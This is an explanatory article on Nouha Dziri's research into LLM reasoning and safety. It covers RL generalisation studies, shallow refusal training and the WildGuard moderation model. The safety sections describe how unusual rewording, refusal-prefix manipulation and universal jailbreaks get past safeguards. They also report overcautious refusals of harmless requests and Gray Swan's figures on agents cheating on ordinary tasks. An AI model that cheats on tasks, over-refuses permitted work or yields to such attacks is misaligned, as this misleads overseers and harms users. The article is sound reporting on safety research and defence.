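Dziri co-supervised two 2025 studies that bear on this dispute, and they point in different directions. In the earlier one, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built 40 generators of mathematics problems in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. Because a program creates each problem, the researchers could control exactly how the test differed from the training. They studied three kinds of generalisation:

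- **Exploratory:** the same method on a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one.
- **Compositional:** two separately learned skills in one problem, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials after practising with whole numbers and, separately, with polynomial roots.
- **Transformative:** a problem where the familiar method fails. A model might practise solving polynomials by testing likely fractions, then face x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns this into a quadratic equation in t⁵.

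The team used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 problems in each setting. Exploratory generalisation improved most. On logic puzzles of the same type as Einstein's, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and by 53 points one level up. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. The gains also disappeared as problems got harder. After training on levels 1 to 4 of the greatest-common-divisor problems, the model solved only 3% at level 5, the same as before training.

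The model improved only slightly on compositional problems, which require combining two skills. It often became good at both skills but rarely combined them, and it did not improve on problems that joined common divisors with polynomial roots. Accuracy on transformative problems, which require a different method, mostly stayed near zero. On one set of matrix problems it fell from 70% to 40%, which suggests that training on the familiar method had made the model less likely to try another.

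Sun and colleagues also tested four reasoning models without further training: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All went from near-perfect accuracy on the easiest problems to near zero on the hardest. Compounding arithmetic errors were only part of the reason. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers about matrix rank, the share of the text spent on calculation fell from about 65% to below 40% as the matrices grew, and guesses replaced it. The calculations it did perform became more accurate. In about 38% of the wrong answers to the easiest problems, the model had found the right answer but rejected it after rechecking.

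The second study is more favourable to RL. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced DELTA, a set of programming problems that includes puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game. In the game, robots carry strips of coloured tape, and the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects each robot according to the colours on its tape. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept any tape containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The team invented both the puzzles and the language for writing solutions, so no model could have seen them in its original training.

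Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. If that covers all 100 test puzzles, it means 12,800 failures in a row, so any hidden ability must have been extremely rare. The team then tried three kinds of training:

1. With a sparse reward, given only when a factory passed every test case, the model learned nothing. This type of RL compares several attempts at the same puzzle, and if all of them score zero there is nothing to learn from.
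2. With a dense reward, equal to the share of test cases passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled. It still almost never produced a complete solution.
3. Starting from the model warmed up with the dense reward, the team switched back to the sparse one. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate suddenly shot up, and the trained model went on to solve the whole family.

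Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, and take it as evidence that RL can discover a new procedure as well as sharpen one the model already has. Both the warm-up and the last stage used RL, and together they took the model from solving none of the problems to solving nearly all of them. Even if the last stage only amplified rare successes, the warm-up had made those successes possible.

Even with the dense reward, the model never produced a complete solution on a harder family, PREPEND. The team also tried replacing the warm-up with practice on easier puzzles. This worked when those puzzles involved matching colour patterns, as HAS does, but not when they involved treating colours as binary numbers, even though the two sets were about equally difficult. We would expect this if the model builds new procedures from related pieces it already has.

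To test generalisation, the team trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training, it solved 70–85% of basic problems but less than 10% of the hardest. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two separately trained features, such as a moving container and gravity, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills worked better here than in *OMEGA* because pieces of code are easier to combine than mathematical strategies. The model still solved almost none of the transformative problems, such as those with starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path forever.

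DELTA thus weakens the strongest reading of "Faith and Fate", that a transformer can only reassemble computations it has already seen. It does not weaken the narrower finding about generalisation, because the HAS test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles. By April 2026, Dziri was arguing, according to Bochman's notes on her keynote, that RL can both sharpen a model's skills and produce new ones, depending on the reward, the data and the difficulty of the task, but that its gains shrink as tasks become less familiar. She objected to sparse rewards because they give no credit to a mostly correct solution and full credit to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

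### Do correct answers show reasoning?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that reasoning models work but doubts the usual explanation of why. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he calls what they do "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He thinks a chain of thought needn't record any reasoning, and that it instead adds text to the model's input that makes a good answer more likely, much as mumbling related words can jog a person's memory.

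His evidence comes mostly from experiments that alter the written chain of thought. In 2025 his laboratory replaced correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University had found in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes substitute for a written chain of thought. These experiments show that the text can mislead us about how a model reached its answer, but they don't rule out reasoning, since the computation could be happening inside the network, as it does in the small transformers that multiply without writing any steps.

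Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of the negative evidence as out of date. A well-known 2025 paper from Apple reported that reasoning models collapse on longer puzzles. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "wrong" and that its results came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. His employer sells these models, but the researchers on the other side also accept that results from small open models may not carry over to the newest ones. The same caution applies to *OMEGA* and DELTA, which tested models from 2025.

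Recent results in mathematics support Bubeck's view of what the models can do. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, an open question about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Bubeck says it did so without a proof checker.

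The model could not have retrieved the unit distance proof whole, because the proof did not yet exist. Kambhampati can still say that a model stitches together familiar steps, but that is hard to distinguish from reasoning when the result is a new solution to a famous open problem. The proof also counts against the idea that errors must accumulate, since a long argument requires either very few errors or a good way of catching them.

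But a list of solved problems doesn't show how often the same models fail, or whether they can reliably carry out a known procedure on a larger case. The multiplication experiments measured that second ability. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want this kind of reliability from an AI system, whether or not they call it reasoning.

Dziri's position in 2026 lies between these two. According to Bochman, she places models on a spectrum between pattern matching and genuine novelty, and counts pattern matching as a form of reasoning, though not enough for deep creativity. Her view has softened since January 2025, when she contrasted mimicking with understanding. She still considers models unreliable on unfamiliar tasks, and has pointed out that systems able to solve Olympiad-style problems can fail at arithmetic with large numbers without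 tools.

Her definition of reasoning also includes efficiency. A system should be able to draw new conclusions from what it has learned without enormous amounts of data and computing power, and she regards this as unsolved. At the DELTA study's default setting of 768 attempts per training step, for example, the 4-billion-parameter model made about 345,000 attempts at one family of puzzles between the return to sparse reward and its breakthrough.

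## Why Dziri calls safety training superficial, and the open tools built in response

Dziri thinks models' trouble with unfamiliar problems also makes them unsafe. In September 2024, Dziri published a blog post titled "Current Paradigms of LLMs Safety Alignment are superficial". "Alignment" here means the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests.

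She returned to the subject in her April 2026 keynote. According to Bochman, she argued that models refuse an obviously harmful request but may comply when someone words the same request unusually, which suggests that they have learned to spot familiar phrasing without much understanding of harm. Training on adversarial prompts (those written to get round a model's safeguards) makes models safer, but people keep finding new ones. So she wants developers to work on safety at every stage, from pretraining to monitoring and stress tests once the model is in use, rather than treat it as a last round of fine-tuning before release.

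### How much does alignment change?

Dziri co-wrote *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), which compared raw models with their aligned versions token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers had an aligned model answer 1,000 queries. At each position, they gave the raw model the query and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. That token was the raw model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models differed mostly over style ("Thank", "Here") or caution ("However", "cannot", "sorry"), and more often near the start of an answer.

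The team then tried to do without alignment training. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three sample answers in front of the user's question. The samples show the raw model how an assistant writes, including its safety disclaimers. With URIAL, the raw versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B could match or beat their aligned versions in the team's evaluation.

But the percentages understate the effect of alignment. At each position, the raw model was continuing text that the aligned model had written. If that text began with "I cannot", the raw model would naturally go on refusing. Changing a single word can turn a helpful answer into a refusal, but that change counts as only one position among hundreds.

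Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much those first words matter. Given 330 harmful instructions, the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The raw Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". So a model can appear safe after learning little more than how to open a refusal. The aligned models seem to have learned roughly that, because their predictions differed from the raw models' mainly in the first few tokens of a response.

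Qi and colleagues trace this to the usual training methods. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the training data lacks that pattern. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training rarely teaches it to recover from one.

Qi and colleagues use "shallow" to refer to how far into a response the training reaches, whereas Dziri's "superficial" refers to which requests trigger a refusal. A model could detect every rewording of a dangerous request and still have protection only at the start of its answers. Both faults may come from training that rewards a shortcut, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

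The shallowness can also be reduced. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal states separate harmful from harmless content more clearly as a response gets longer, provided that researchers read those states at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn. This counts against the idea that models recognize harm only through familiar phrases, since they may carry information about harm without acting on it.

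It is less clear how well the diagnosis fits the newest models. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still calls safety alignment in current LLMs shallow, but the evidence it cites is 2024 work by Qi and colleagues, who tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Gemma.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

A model that refuses every request containing an alarming word will also refuse harmless ones. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, but the model's training data may have included "kill" mostly in requests it was supposed to refuse.

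In 2024 Dziri and her colleagues released WildTeaming, which studies how real users try to get round safeguards and generates test prompts from what it finds. The same project produced WildJailbreak, a training set that pairs harmful requests with harmless lookalikes. If "kill" appeared in 100 training prompts and all of them should be refused, a model could get every one right by refusing whenever the word appears. If the set also included 100 harmless prompts about killing processes, weeds or time, the word would no longer predict the right response, and the model would have to use the rest of the sentence. WildJailbreak also includes harmless requests in an adversarial style, so that odd phrasing alone isn't a reason to refuse.

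Ai2 trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Tulu-2, one of its chat models, on this data. The model complied with 79.8% of 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts before the training and 2.3% afterwards. Its refusals of harmless adversarial prompts rose from none to 3 out of 250 (1.2%). The test prompts came from WildJailbreak itself, so the result shows that a model can learn to handle a known family of attacks, but not whether it can handle new kinds of wording, which is the subject of Dziri's criticism.

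The use of both harmful and harmless requests has since spread from training data to evaluation. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless requests about the same type of harm. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

### WildGuard

A developer can also leave the chatbot as it is and have a second model check the conversation. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), with Dziri as last author, introduced an open moderation model for this purpose. The model, also called WildGuard, classifies whether the user's prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

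The Python question shows why the third judgement is necessary. One chatbot might give the command for stopping the process, and another might reply, "I can't provide instructions for acts of violence." Neither response is harmful, so a tool that checks only for harm would pass both. WildGuard should label the prompt harmless and the second response a refusal, and the two labels together show that the second chatbot is overcautious. If the prompt had asked for help with a burglary, a refusal would have been right. Lack of information is also a good reason to decline, and the workers who wrote FaithDial had the wizard admit when its source held no answer.

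The training set has 86,759 items covering 13 kinds of risk across privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Most of it is synthetic. The team generated prompts, asked several LLMs to write both compliant responses and refusals, and had GPT-4 check the labels. In a sample of 500 items, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful responses and 95% for refusals. The team added 1,888 prompts from real users and about 9,500 that annotators had written for earlier safety datasets, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, to make all three judgements at once.

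The table gives F1 scores on the team's own test set, which human annotators labelled.

| Moderation model | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard2 | 70.9 | 66.5 | 53.8 |
| Best earlier open tool for each task | 78.5 | 76.8 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4 | 87.9 | 77.3 | 92.4 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 75.4 | 88.6 |

WildGuard clearly improved on earlier open tools at judging prompts and detecting refusals, but not at judging responses. The top scores for judging responses are close together, perhaps because people disagree about what counts as a harmful response. Annotators agreed less on that question than on the other two. The paper's headline 26.4% improvement in refusal detection is a relative gain over a weaker tool. WildGuard's lead over the best other open tool was 15.5 points.

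The comparison also supports Dziri's view that safety systems depend on familiar wording. Llama-Guard2 scored 85.6 on direct prompts and 46.1 on adversarial ones. WildGuard, which was trained on adversarial prompts, fell only from 91.7 to 85.5. When Rao and colleagues removed the synthetic adversarial prompts from WildGuard's training data, its score on adversarial prompts dropped to 77.1. Removing the prompts that came from real users, about 2% of the data, lowered its score on ToxicChat, a benchmark made from real conversations, by 10.3 points.

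WildGuard cut the share of successful attacks from 79.8% to 2.4% when used as a filter around the version of Tulu-2 without WildJailbreak training, and the chatbot refused 0.4% of harmless prompts. With Llama-Guard2 as the filter, 53.1% of attacks still succeeded. WildGuard was about as effective as retraining the chatbot, and using both lowered the rate to 0.7%. This is good evidence for combining monitoring with training, as Dziri recommends, although the test prompts again came from WildJailbreak.

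Newer open tools have overtaken WildGuard on some tasks. In November 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* ranked it second among open moderation models, with 82.8% accuracy against 85.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, though their confidence intervals overlapped. In August 2026, *RealGuard* gave WildGuard 77.9 and Roblox Guard 81.4 for judging responses, but the two were almost level on refusals.

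Moderation models have also become smaller and more flexible. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a model with 0.8 billion parameters, about a ninth of WildGuard's size, averages 90.9 on seven benchmarks of harmful prompts. According to *TRACE* (2026), YuFeng-XGuard, which was trained on 2.8 million examples, explains its judgements and lets users define their own risk categories. WildGuard doesn't identify the kind of harm it detects.

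### The case for and against open safety tools

Ai2 published WildGuard's weights and training data, so other researchers can look for gaps in the data, rerun the tests and compare the same model with newer ones years later. A company that relies on a closed moderation service has to pay for each check, and the provider can change the service at any time. WildGuard runs without closed models, but the team used GPT-4 to check labels and OpenAI's moderation service to label the prompts from real users, so WildGuard may repeat some of those systems' mistakes.

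The main argument for restricting such tools is that attackers can study them too. Someone with a copy of a filter can try prompts against it until one gets through, without any provider noticing. Rao and colleagues also recognised that people could use their dataset to create harmful content, and planned to release it under terms of agreement.

Gray Swan publishes the results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. If developers could train on the items, a high score might reflect only that training. The case for secrecy is weaker for a moderation model, because outsiders need access to find out what it misses.

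A company can run WildGuard, an open filter, on its own servers, where users can't switch it off. But anyone who downloads a chatbot's weights can run the chatbot without a filter, so Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without safety classifiers.

### Whose values?

A moderation model needs a definition of harm, and Rao and colleagues acknowledged that others might prefer a different one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which Dziri co-wrote, considers how a chatbot should respond when people's values differ, and distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. If asked whether assisted dying should be legal, an "Overton" pluralistic model would present the range of reasonable answers, while a steerable one would answer from whatever perspective the user chose. A distributionally pluralistic model would give each answer as often as a particular population does, so if 60% of people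 said yes, it would say yes 60% of the time. The roadmap presents evidence that standard alignment may reduce distributional pluralism.

Another of her papers, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), suggests one way to make models steerable. Dziri and her co-authors used a separate reward model for each kind of fault, such as false or irrelevant statements, and could change a chatbot's behaviour by combining the reward models differently. She also co-wrote RewardBench (2024), a benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety that tests whether reward models give the better of two answers a higher score.

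### Do stronger safeguards answer the criticism?

Some leading models have withstood determined attacks, so safety training may not always be superficial. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested four leading models with several hundred thousand prompts and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to find.

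So unusual wording doesn't defeat every system. But FAR.AI tested whole systems, and it credits the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which can include filters and monitors as well as refusal training. The chatbot inside a well-protected system could still have superficial safety training if other layers catch what it misses. The result supports Dziri's remedy more than it tests her claim that safety training is superficial.

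FAR.AI also built its attacks from known techniques and held some back. Passing the test therefore shows that a system can do more than recognise a fixed list of phrases, because it can cope with many combinations of known techniques, but it doesn't show that the system can cope with new ones. Some of the failures also don't fit her explanation. *News*, FAR.AI's page of research summaries, describes a May 2026 test in which attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98–100% of the time. A published jailbreak for the previous model worked without changes. Its wording was already public, so at least part of the problem was that the developer hadn't fixed a known weakness.

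Newer models still fail occasionally. In November 2026 Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of succeeding with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing the 2.9% rate would have even odds of at least one success after about 24 tries. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may block a user who keeps trying, but a low failure rate per attempt is not enough on its own to prevent misuse.

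Agents take actions as well as writing text. An agent can do damage while carrying out a harmless request, so checking the user's prompt and the final response may miss what went wrong in between. Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and its November figures range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst as agents.

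Dziri now works mainly on agents, according to Bochman. She expects that tools, retrieval and verification will make up for some reasoning failures. Tools also give an agent more ways to cause harm, so developers have to monitor how it uses them.
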